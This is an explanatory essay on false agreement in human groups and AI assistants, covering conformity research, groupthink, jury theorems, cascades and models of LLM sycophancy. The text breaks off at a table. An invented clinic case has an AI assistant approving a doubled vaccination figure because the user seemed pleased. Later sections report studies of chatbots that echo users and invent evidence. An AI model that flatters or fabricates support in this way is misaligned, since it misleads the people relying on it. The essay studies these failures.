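# How groups of people and AI systems can surface errors and resist false agreement

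## How groups come to agree on mistakes

Groups sometimes approve plans that contain mistakes, even when a member has noticed them. Members hold back doubts, adopt one another's conclusions or go along with whoever runs the meeting. AI assistants now help with many of these decisions by drafting plans, giving advice and checking work, and they can confirm a mistake as well as catch one. Psychologists, organisational researchers and computer scientists have studied parts of this problem, often using different terms for the same thing. An invented case makes the terms easier to follow.

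A hospital team of four is planning a weekend vaccination clinic. Six nurses will each give 12 injections an hour for seven hours on Saturday and seven on Sunday, a total of 1,008. The team leader's draft lists 2,016, because she doubled the total to allow for two days when it already covered both. She pastes the draft into an AI assistant, writes that she is pleased with it and asks for a check. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system trained on text that underlies current chat assistants and agents. It answers that the figures look sound, and she forwards the draft and the answer to her colleagues. The pharmacist reads the assistant's answer and doesn't check the figures herself. The logistics officer trusts the pharmacist, who has run several clinics. A trainee nurse has noticed the double counting but says nothing because everyone else seems satisfied.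 The team approves the plan unanimously, and the hospital invites 2,000 people to a clinic that can vaccinate about half of them.

### Four ways an error survives

The unanimous vote looks the same whichever of four things went wrong, and each calls for a different repair.

If nobody saw the error, a leader who asks for objections will hear none. The team needs someone to redo the sum from the number of nurses and hours, or a member who knows something the others do not. Sometimes the members hold the answer between them without knowing it. One may know that the 14 hours span both days, and another that the leader doubled the total. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when members can find the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

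Perhaps someone noticed the mistake and kept silent, as the trainee did. In that case a better calculator adds little, because someone in the group already knows the right answer. The leader can make it easier to speak up by collecting written views before the discussion, giving her own opinion last, or letting people report problems anonymously.

If the trainee had spoken and the leader had moved on to the next item, encouraging him to speak up again would not have solved the problem, and might have taught him that speaking is useless. A team that ignores objections needs rules that make them harder to ignore, such as requiring a written answer to every objection before it approves a plan, or giving one member the power to delay the vote.

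Finally, the checker may have copied the first verdict. The clinic plan appeared to pass two checks, one by the assistant and one by the pharmacist, but the pharmacist had only read the assistant's check. The remedy is independent review, in which the reviewer did not produce the work, forms a judgement before seeing anyone else's verdict, and can report it freely. The pharmacist met only the first of these conditions.

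People can easily overestimate how independent their judgements are. Judgements are independent when their errors do not share a cause, so two people who never speak to each other are still not judging independently if they rely on the same faulty spreadsheet. If the leader had sent the draft to two assistants built on the same LLM, both might have missed the same double counting, even though neither would have seen the other's answer. Mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and they make a second opinion less useful than it seems.

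Several of these failures happened at once in the clinic. If the hospital had responded with a course on speaking up, the trainee might have learned to raise concerns while the pharmacist's check remained ineffective.

### Conformity, silence and dissent

Conformity means moving one's stated view towards that of others, either because they seem well informed or to avoid social penalties. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) introduced the distinction between these motives. It separated informational influence, accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, from normative influence, going along with what others expect. The logistics officer's conformity is informational, and the trainee's is mostly normative, though he may also have wondered whether his colleagues knew something he did not.

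Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students on a version of Solomon Asch's line-judging task, in which the experimenter's accomplices unanimously give a plainly wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with the accomplices followed them an average of 7.08 times out of 24, compared with 5.92 for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Writing down their own judgement first had a much larger effect, cutting the face-to-face average to 1.67, even though the students did not sign the sheet and threw it away afterwards. Writing on a pad that they wiped clean after each round helped less. A shared goal made the anonymous students less accurate. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, these students followed the accomplices 12.47 times on average, up from 5.92, and seven of the fifteen mentioned a sense of obligation to the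 others. Each condition had only about a dozen students, and many in the anonymous condition did not realise that nobody could identify them, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight.

It also matters whether a person who conforms has changed their mind. Psychologists call it compliance when someone agrees in public but keeps their own view in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* distinguishes this from acceptance, where the private view changes too. A secret ballot would have revealed the trainee's doubt, but it would have revealed none from the logistics officer, who believed the figure.

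Pluralistic ignorance occurs when each group member who disagrees believes they are the only one, and so stays quiet. If two people in a meeting silently doubt a plan, each takes the other for a supporter, which keeps both silent. In *Groupthink*, Aldag (2022) traces the idea to the psychologist Richard Schanck, writing in the 1930s.

Whether people break that silence depends partly on what they expect to happen to them. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not be held against the speaker. The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson had found large differences in this between teams in a single hospital. One nurse told her that you are "never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager" about a drug error, while a nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!" *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) distinguishes safety from cohesiveness,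 since members of a close-knit group may be less willing to challenge each other. It also reports a survey of 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Once Edmondson took psychological safety into account, confidence in the team's abilities no longer predicted whether members asked for help, sought feedback or talked about mistakes. She had expected people to admit errors only if they thought the team could do something useful with the information.

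When someone disagrees with a group, it may matter whether they believe their own objection. An authentic dissenter does, while a devil's advocate, whether a person or an AI, argues against a view because they were assigned to. If the leader had asked the logistics officer to attack the plan, he would have been a devil's advocate, and he might have attacked the parking arrangements. The trainee knew where the fault lay, and his objection would have been authentic. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the two kinds of challenge. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says she prefers real dissenters because a person who truly believes something different stimulates the thinking of others, and role-play does not allow the same argument.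 She adds that a challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong.

### Sycophancy and its neighbours

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering someone to please them, regardless of the evidence. In a person, the term refers to a motive, but in an LLM it refers to a pattern in the output, where answers follow what the user seems to want to hear. Using the term this way doesn't require assuming that the LLM wants to please. A group reaches sycophantic consensus when its members agree because they want to please or fit in, not because of the evidence.

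An assistant that agrees with a user isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where an assistant endorses a claim that called for correction or qualification. It treats a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault. If the plan had promised 1,008 injections, "the figures look sound" would have been the correct reply, and an assistant that invented an objection would have wasted the team's time.

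Deference to an expert can be just as reasonable when the expert's knowledge covers the question and the expert has looked into it. If the pharmacist says how long the vaccine keeps outside a refrigerator, her training makes her word good evidence, and the logistics officer should normally accept it. But her training has no bearing on whether someone counted Sunday twice, and she had not done the sum.

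One way to tell sycophancy from honest agreement is to keep the work the same and change what the person wants to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues built tests of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), giving assistants the same poem, argument or mathematical solution with a note that the user likes or dislikes it. Such tests work less well for flattery of the person. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues use the term social sycophancy for answers that affirm the user's actions or self-image, and point out that these answers may contradict what the user said. For example, someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" may be hoping to hear that they didn't.

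Training an LLM on human approval can teach it to agree with users, even when they are wrong. Developers show people pairs of answers and record which one each person prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, the preference model, to predict what people will like, and then adjust the LLM until its answers score highly. If the raters even slightly favour answers that share their opinions, the preference model learns to give agreement a higher score, and the LLM learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when this happens. In its idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β the strength of training, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an LLM would at first confirm the figure of 2,016 half the time, and confirming it always scores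 one point more than correcting it. With β at 1 the share of confirmations rises to 73 per cent, and with β at 2 to 88 per cent. The effect is strongest where the LLM was unsure to begin with, and one that started out confirming the error only 1 per cent of the time would reach just under 3 per cent with β at 1.

How strongly raters prefer agreeable answers is less settled. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference in three collections of human choices. The more agreeable answer won a larger share of comparisons than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often widest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or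 personal matters, voters on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters recruited across five countries for a project on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These preferences seem to depend more on who the raters are and what developers ask of them than on any general human taste for flattery. The commercial incentive is clearer, because participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the assistant again.

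Approval cannot be the whole cause either. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed small LLMs a question together with wrong answers from other models, and compared versions before and after training on human feedback. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the version without that training abandoned correct answers at least as often as the trained version. Giving way to peers is closer to conformity than to flattering a user, so the result does not contradict the account by Shapira and colleagues. But it does mean that a developer who removed any preference for flattery from the ratings could still end up with an assistant that follows the crowd.

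### Groupthink

Much of the popular concern about false agreement comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who introduced his theory of groupthink in 1971. Janis studied American foreign-policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that close-knit groups under stress, cut off from outside experts and led by someone who has stated a preference, seek agreement at the expense of critical thought. Members censor themselves, put pressure on doubters and mistake silence for consent. They then examine too few alternatives, ignore the risks of the one they favour and make bad decisions.

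Groupthink has fared poorly as a complete theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in a quarter of a century, none of which supported the full causal chain. Groups did discuss less when leaders restricted discussion, but few experiments found that the resulting decisions were worse. Cohesion, which Janis thought essential, had little effect when researchers measured it as mutual liking. Aldag reports that Won-Woo Park later tested 23 of the theory's predictions in an experiment. Two held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. In other work that Aldag cites, more cohesive groups showed less self-censorship and more dissent. There is better evidence for the separate observations, made before Janis, that people suppress doubts and yield to majorities. The claim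 that these behaviors form a single syndrome, caused by closeness and regularly leading to bad decisions, lacks support.

### Outcomes and evidence

Those experiments on leadership show why three outcomes need to be kept separate. Dissent is voiced when someone expresses disagreement. Information is shared when the others learn a relevant fact they had lacked. Decision quality is how well the group chose, judged against a correct answer or a later result. If the trainee says "I'm not comfortable with this plan", he has voiced dissent but shared almost no information. If he says that the 14 hours already cover both days, he has shared information, but the leader may still dismiss it, and the decision improves only if the team changes the number.

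Gains in one outcome do not guarantee gains in the next. Dissenters are sometimes wrong, and a team that accepts every objection will spoil some good plans. A fair measure of decision quality therefore includes the errors a procedure introduces as well as those it removes. Similarly, in Edmondson's theory, psychological safety helps a team's customers only indirectly, through what members then do.

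Evidence on these outcomes comes from formal models, laboratory experiments, field trials, and surveys and observation. Researchers use formal models, like that of Shapira and colleagues, to work out what follows from stated assumptions. They can prove that a small bias in ratings is enough to produce more agreement, but they cannot use the model to measure how large the bias is in practice. Laboratory experiments assign people to conditions at random, which makes it possible to identify causes, but they usually involve strangers doing short tasks with little at stake. Field trials make the same kind of comparison in real work, so the results are more relevant to practice, but the reasons for them are harder to isolate. Surveys and observation cover ordinary teams over longer periods, but a team in which people speak freely may also have a better manager, and the data are seldom enough to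 separate the two effects.

Case reports can trace a single warning from the person who noticed the problem to the person who dismissed it, in more detail than any experiment can. Groupthink researchers have used them mainly to develop theory, according to James Esser's 1998 review, *alive and well after 25 years*. Case reports are weaker for testing theory. Janis built his theory of groupthink chiefly on fiascos, which cannot show how many close-knit groups with the same habits decided well.

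## What formal models say about agreement and dissent

### Independent judges and shared errors

The oldest mathematical argument for trusting a group's verdict is the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct, and that each member independently picks the correct answer with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

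Suppose five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84 per cent. With 25 such judges the figure is about 98 per cent. The majority does better than a single judge because the judges err on different questions, so those who are wrong are usually outvoted. With poor judges the effect reverses. If each of the five is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time also does worse by voting with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, because the majority of the three is right only 79 per cent of the time.

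Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops members from influencing each other's votes, but they can still make the same errors for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several, including common evidence, a common way of thinking, and a room too hot and noisy to concentrate in. One measure of the loss is the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would give an average estimate as precise as the group's. For n judges whose errors have correlation r, it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Five judges with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is two. Researchers have also measured correlated errors between AI models, so a panel of five LLMs may be worth far fewer than five independent reviewers.

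The formula assumes that every pair of judges has the same correlation, and it describes averages rather than votes. How often a majority is right also depends on the pattern behind the correlation. If five judges all copy one source in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest, r is 0.5 and the majority is right 77 per cent of the time. If the cases range from some that nearly everyone gets right to some that nearly everyone gets wrong, a majority with the same correlation can be right only 72 per cent of the time, barely better than a single judge.

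Shared evidence also limits how accurate a group can be, however large it is. Suppose the clinic's planning spreadsheet is sound for nine questions in ten, and each team member answers those correctly 75 per cent of the time. On the tenth question the spreadsheet is misleading, and each member is right only 25 per cent of the time. Members are still right 70 per cent of the time overall, and a majority of five is right 82 per cent of the time. But a majority of a thousand would be right only about 90 per cent of the time, because larger groups are more likely to get the misleading questions wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general version of this result, in which large groups are more accurate than small ones but remain fallible.

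### Information cascades

People with separate evidence can still lose their independence if they announce their conclusions one at a time. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models a queue of people who each choose between two actions. Each person has a private clue, called a signal, and sees earlier people's choices but not their signals. Nobody wants to please anyone or fears standing out. An informational cascade begins when the earlier choices outweigh a person's own signal, so that copying is rational whatever the signal is. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

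Suppose a committee votes aloud, in turn, and each member has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first member votes with her signal, and so does the second. If his signal conflicts with her vote, the evidence is evenly balanced, and this version assumes he follows his own signal. Everyone can therefore work out both signals from the votes. If the first two votes agree, the third member follows them whatever her own signal is, because two signals outweigh one. Her vote reveals nothing about her signal, so the fourth member is in the same position, as is everyone after him. If the first two votes disagree, they cancel out and the third member votes as if she were the first.

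In each pair, both people are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. A split restarts the process, so the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 per cent, however many people follow. An endless line of people voting in public is about as accurate as the majority of five people voting in secret. The majority of 25 secret votes would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

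The result depends on how people break ties. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided people toss a coin, which makes the second vote less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25 per cent.

Voting order also matters, and putting the best judge first can make the group less accurate. If the first voter is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else 70 per cent, all the others should defer to her, so the group is also right 71 per cent of the time. If the first voter were right only 69 per cent of the time, the second would trust his own signal, later voters would learn from both votes, and the group would be right about 80 per cent of the time. Committees that have changed their voting order provide a real-world test of this.

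The agreement a cascade produces is also fragile. Pressure to conform normally grows with the size of the majority, but people who join a cascade after it has started add no evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that a public announcement slightly less reliable than one person's signal can be enough to make the next person use their own information again. One sceptical report can therefore undo a consensus of thousands based on only two early votes.

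Cascades need people to choose in sequence and in public, without revealing their reasons. If members disclosed their signals as well as their votes, the evidence would keep accumulating and a wrong trend would eventually reverse. Limiting people to a few options also contributes to cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range, since a finely graded choice reveals more of what someone knows. A committee that asks each member for a probability would lose less information than one that asks for a yes or no.

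### When unanimity weakens the evidence

An additional witness who agrees can make a conclusion less safe, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true*, using the example of a police identity parade. In experiments with staged crimes, witnesses picked out the culprit 52 per cent of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80 per cent of them still chose somebody, so an innocent suspect in a line of six has about a 13 per cent chance of being picked. Gunn and colleagues then supposed that 1 per cent of parades are badly biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

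If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79 per cent, two raise it to 91 and three to 94. The probability then falls to 88 per cent with five identifications and 59 with ten. Ten witnesses who are each right about half the time have about a 1 in 700 chance of all identifying a guilty suspect in a fair identity parade, whereas in a biased parade this happens about a third of the time. A long unanimous run is therefore better evidence of bias than of guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

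Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, that required acquittal if all the judges found a defendant guilty. Their calculation for a court of 23 judges supports the rule under plausible error rates, but they note that real judges confer, which the model doesn't account for.

The paradox arises only if the possible fault would make agreement more likely than the truth would. If witnesses in a fair parade recognised a guilty suspect 95 per cent of the time, unanimity would keep strengthening the case, because honest witnesses would usually agree. The model also assumes that a biased parade affects every witness and provides no evidence about guilt. If witnesses in a biased parade were still somewhat more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, confidence would dip and then recover as more of them agreed. Unanimity is therefore a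 reason to look for a shared cause when the question is hard and competent people usually differ, but not when it is a simple sum.

### Subordinates who report to a boss

In the models so far, people say what they believe. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines why an employee might not say what they believe, even with no taste for flattery. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the set-up simply. A boss needs to estimate some quantity and has a rough idea of it. An employee can get a better estimate by working harder, but the boss cannot observe the effort. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate.

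An employee who is rewarded for matching the boss's estimate, and has some idea of what it is, will shade his report towards it. Suppose the logistics officer's own research suggests that 1,000 people will come to the clinic, but he gathers that the leader expects about 2,000. If his bonus depends on matching her estimate, he should report his best guess of it given everything he knows, perhaps 1,400. She may then take 1,400 as partial confirmation of her view, although much of the difference between 1,000 and 1,400 came from her own expectation.

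The boss cannot easily fix this by paying more for agreement, because a stronger reward makes employees work harder but also shade their reports more toward the boss's view. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort from employees in exchange for honest reports. Employees' wish to conform also favours centralised decisions. These conclusions depend on subjective evaluation. If the true value becomes known later, as with attendance at a clinic, the firm can reward accuracy instead, provided the employee still works there and somebody compares the forecast with the result.

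An adviser can benefit from agreeing even when nobody rewards agreement itself. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), sycophancy arises because people examine an answer less closely when it confirms what they expected, so an adviser who agrees faces less scrutiny. In the model, when checking does not depend on the answer, concern for reputation leads advisers to exaggerate instead. The remedy is therefore to check answers that confirm expectations as often as those that don't, which the clinic's pharmacist failed to do.

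### What an AI intermediary should disclose

An organisation could also use an AI assistant to collect reports and pass them on. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) analyses how much the assistant should reveal before people report. In their model, two regional managers must each adjust their activity. Each knows whether local conditions call for an increase or a decrease, and each privately wants a stronger or weaker response than headquarters does. Both also lose if their plans diverge. The assistant has the company-wide forecast, which determines how large the adjustments should be. It announces something about the forecast, then relays the managers' reports to each other, and the managers choose their adjustments.

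A manager's colleague adjusts only part of the way towards a reported preference, so a manager with moderate aims can gain by claiming stronger ones. Exaggerating becomes worthwhile once the expected forecast exceeds (1 + γ)β/h, where γ is the importance of coordination, β is the size of the managers' private bias and h is how strongly the ideal adjustment responds to the forecast. In one example, the threshold is 1.2 and forecasts range from 1.01 to 1.35. The best policy for the firm is to have the assistant announce the exact forecast unless it lies between about 1.10 and 1.30, and otherwise reveal only that range. The average forecast within that range is 1.2, just low enough for the managers to report their preferences honestly. The firm loses some precision in the forecast but gets more informative reports.

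In this model, people can share more information and make decisions that are worse for the firm. When coordination matters enough (γ above about 0.41), managers who know each other's preferences accommodate them so much that both drift away from the firm's goal. The firm then does best to reveal the whole forecast and have managers report their local conditions but not their preferences. The managers also do better under this policy than they would by talking directly without the assistant. When coordination matters less, the firm's preferred policy can leave managers worse off than direct conversation, because it may discourage them from revealing their preferences, and they value knowing each other's preferences more than the firm does.

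These refinements gain little when everyone agrees on whether to expand or cut back. In one such case, revealing the full forecast reduced the firm's losses by 3.3 per cent compared with direct conversation, and fine-tuning the disclosure added only about 0.07 per cent. Timing matters more when a manager might want to move in the opposite direction from headquarters. Suppose the assistant will announce either a low forecast of 0.5 or a high one of 1.5, with equal probability, and a reluctant manager's preferred adjustment is the forecast minus 1. If he hears the low forecast first, he wants an adjustment of −0.5, opposite to headquarters' direction, and has a reason to misreport local conditions. If he must report before hearing the forecast, a lie would help him if it turns out to be low but hurt him three times as much if it turns out to be high, because his colleague would react three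 times as strongly to the false report. He therefore reports truthfully, and the assistant can release the forecast afterwards, in time for the decision.

Collecting reports before revealing context is also a common way to keep judgements independent, but Sinchaisri and Wang arrive at it through a different argument. In their model, managers act strategically, have conflicting interests and know the assistant's policy in advance. Where several patterns of reporting are possible, Sinchaisri and Wang assume the one that is best for the firm. The result does not apply to honest people who give too much weight to the first figure they hear. It also does not depend on AI, since a human intermediary with the same information could follow the same policy.

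### Disagreement in networks of researchers

In cascades, people learn from each other's choices. Scientists can also share their data, but Zollman (2007) found that a scientific community may be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results. In his simulations, researchers choose between two options, one of which is better, and each keeps testing the one that currently looks more promising. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early trials of the better option can convince the whole community to abandon it. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, misleading results take longer to influence the whole community, and some researchers keep testing the better option long enough to show that it is better. The more reliable communities also take longer to agree.

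*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's settings and found that restricting communication helps only in a narrow range of them, where the problem is hard because there are few researchers, small samples and little difference between the options. With larger samples or a clearer difference, early results seldom mislead, and sharing everything doesn't reduce accuracy. Real communities rarely know which situation they are in, so the model is a poor reason to restrict communication between colleagues.

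The more general point, that temporary disagreement helps a group explore before it settles, still holds. Restricted communication or strong initial convictions can preserve that disagreement, but a community with both may never converge. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that delaying agreement also does harm when a successful theory is already available, because people go without its benefits.

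### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

The most direct model of AI sycophancy concerns a single person. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) set out to explain reports of people becoming convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, given what she assumes about her source. She starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, and the more she believes a claim, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever will most increase her belief in the opinion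 she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.

In a model by Chandra and colleagues, a user who assumes that the chatbot is impartial multiplies the odds of a false claim by 1.5 each time the chatbot reports evidence for it. Twelve more reports for the claim than against it make her 99 per cent sure. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often users became that sure. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and when every reply was, half of the users ended up convinced of the false claim. A chatbot that made up evidence at random also misled some users, but fewer, because what it made up did not depend on the user's opinion.

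Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user states the false claim, a chatbot that always looks for support will find true evidence for it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an item chosen at random. When she states the true claim, the chatbot presents evidence for the false one only 16 per cent of the time. Once she is more than about 71 per cent convinced of the false claim, she states it so often that most of the true evidence she hears supports it, and on average each round takes her further from the truth.

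Chandra and colleagues also gave the user an accurate understanding of how the chatbot works, leaving her uncertain only about how often it flatters. She was misled much less often. She was still misled more often than by an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, but the rate fell at higher levels because heavy flattery is easy to detect. A chatbot limited to true statements misled her more often than one that fabricated, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Real users may gain less from being informed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,800 participants in which labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it affected them.

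The title calls users "ideal" because they reason perfectly, but the first user falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and the large effects depend on that assumption. The informed user's risk is necessarily small. If every level of sycophancy is equally likely, as she assumes, Bayes' rule implies that at most about 1 per cent of conversations can bring her to 99 per cent confidence in the false claim. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small increases in risk matter with a billion users. But United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* overstates the result by calling the spiral "structurally guaranteed" whatever the user's initial scepticism. Many simulated users reached the truth, and a stronger initial belief in it made spirals rarer.

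The user in the model also has nobody else to consult. A colleague who had separate evidence and reported it before hearing her opinion would give her information that the feedback between her and the chatbot could not distort.

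## Laboratory experiments on dissent in human groups

### Asch's lines and the lone ally

A second opinion can help even when it contains no useful evidence, because it makes disagreeing easier. Solomon Asch showed this in the 1950s with a line-judging task that Deutsch and Gerard later adapted. He seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were accomplices. The real participant sat second from last, so he heard almost everyone else before answering. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all named the same wrong line, which was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short.

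Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8 per cent of the rounds in which the rest of the group gave the same wrong answer. Students who judged the same lines alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. Individual scores varied widely. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, reported that 29 participants made no errors, six gave way every time, and just over half erred three times or fewer. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present human nature, objects that most accounts stress the conformity and overlook the independent answers, which were the majority.

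Later experiments have produced similar results. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith in which 44 close replications averaged an error rate of 25 per cent. In Franzen and Mader's own experiment, students in Bern made errors 33 per cent of the time, while other students, who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, made errors 25 per cent of the time. On hard questions, money may instead increase conformity. Robert Baron and colleagues gave 90 people an eyewitness task and offered some of them $20 for a top score. The offer roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was difficult. People who want to be right but can't tell what the answer is have good reason to listen to others.

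Asch interviewed the participants afterwards. Some who went along with the majority had decided the others must be right. Others didn't want to spoil the results, or thought that seeing the lines differently revealed a defect they should hide. Even some who kept disagreeing believed the majority was correct, but felt obliged to report what they saw.

The size of the majority mattered less than whether it was unanimous. Participants erred in 3.6 per cent of rounds when they faced one accomplice, 13.6 per cent with two and 31.8 per cent with three. Adding more accomplices, up to fifteen, made little further difference. Having one partner who gave the right answers cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level.

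Asch also tried partners who disagreed with the majority by giving a different wrong answer. When the majority chose a moderately wrong line and the partner chose a worse one, participants erred only 9 per cent of the time. The partner ended the unanimity, though his answers were worse than the majority's and so can't have helped as evidence about the lines. The participant was no longer the only person disagreeing, and a divided group looks less reliable than a unanimous one. A textbook from Macmillan describes an experiment by Allen and Levine in which conformity fell even when the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines well. In the vaccination clinic, a colleague who objected to the parking might have made it easier for the trainee to mention the double counting.

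A partner who disagrees with the majority but is also wrong helps less if his answer lies between the majority's answer and the correct one. When the majority chose the worst line and the partner chose the moderately wrong one, the majority's influence fell by only about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate, like the partner's.

Nemeth and Chiles (1988), in *Modelling courage*, proposed that hearing a dissenter, even a mistaken one, makes people more independent later. Asch's results suggest that this effect depends on how the dissenter's support ends. In one version, a truthful partner supported the participant for six rounds and then joined the majority. Errors immediately rose to about the level Asch saw when participants had no partner. When the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean, errors rose less. An ally who backs down mid-meeting may therefore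 leave a doubter no better off than if the ally had never spoken.

### The hidden profile task

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the hidden profile, a task in which each group member starts with only some of the facts, and those facts favour a wrong option. Unlike Asch's participants, who could see the right answer and only had to say it, no member can identify the best option at the start, so asking people for their honest opinions may only bring out more support for the wrong one. When every member had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option, compared with 18 per cent when the facts were divided in this way.

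Facts that more members know are more likely to come up in discussion, partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of three members has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. The chance that at least one of them mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a fact that only one of them knows. Members also tend to repeat facts that the others already know and facts that support their own preference.

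Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. As *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises their result, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members held different facts than when every member had all the facts. Larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the time on shared facts, but they didn't necessarily mention more of the facts that only one member had. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors a university had nominated for a teaching award, and found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the members discussed.

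But sharing the facts isn't always enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people misleading individual information about job candidates, then had them read a record of a group discussion that included every fact. Most still missed the best candidate, because they judged each new fact by whether it fitted the preference they had already formed. If the same thing happens in meetings, having everyone read out their notes would share more information but might not improve the decision.

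### Disagreement when nobody is right

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the right option. They gave some groups information meant to split them between two wrong options, but only 12 per cent of these groups found the right one, compared with 24 per cent of groups whose information favoured a single wrong option. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, point out that many members didn't prefer the option their facts favoured. At most 15 of the 57 groups had the intended pattern of preferences, so the study was a weak test of whether disagreement helps.

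Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their preferences before putting them into groups. Students in groups of three had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only three of C's good points and all three bad ones, along with all four good points and only two bad ones for each rival. In pretests, 87 per cent of people given the full information chose C, compared with 11 per cent of those given one member's share.

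| What members preferred before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
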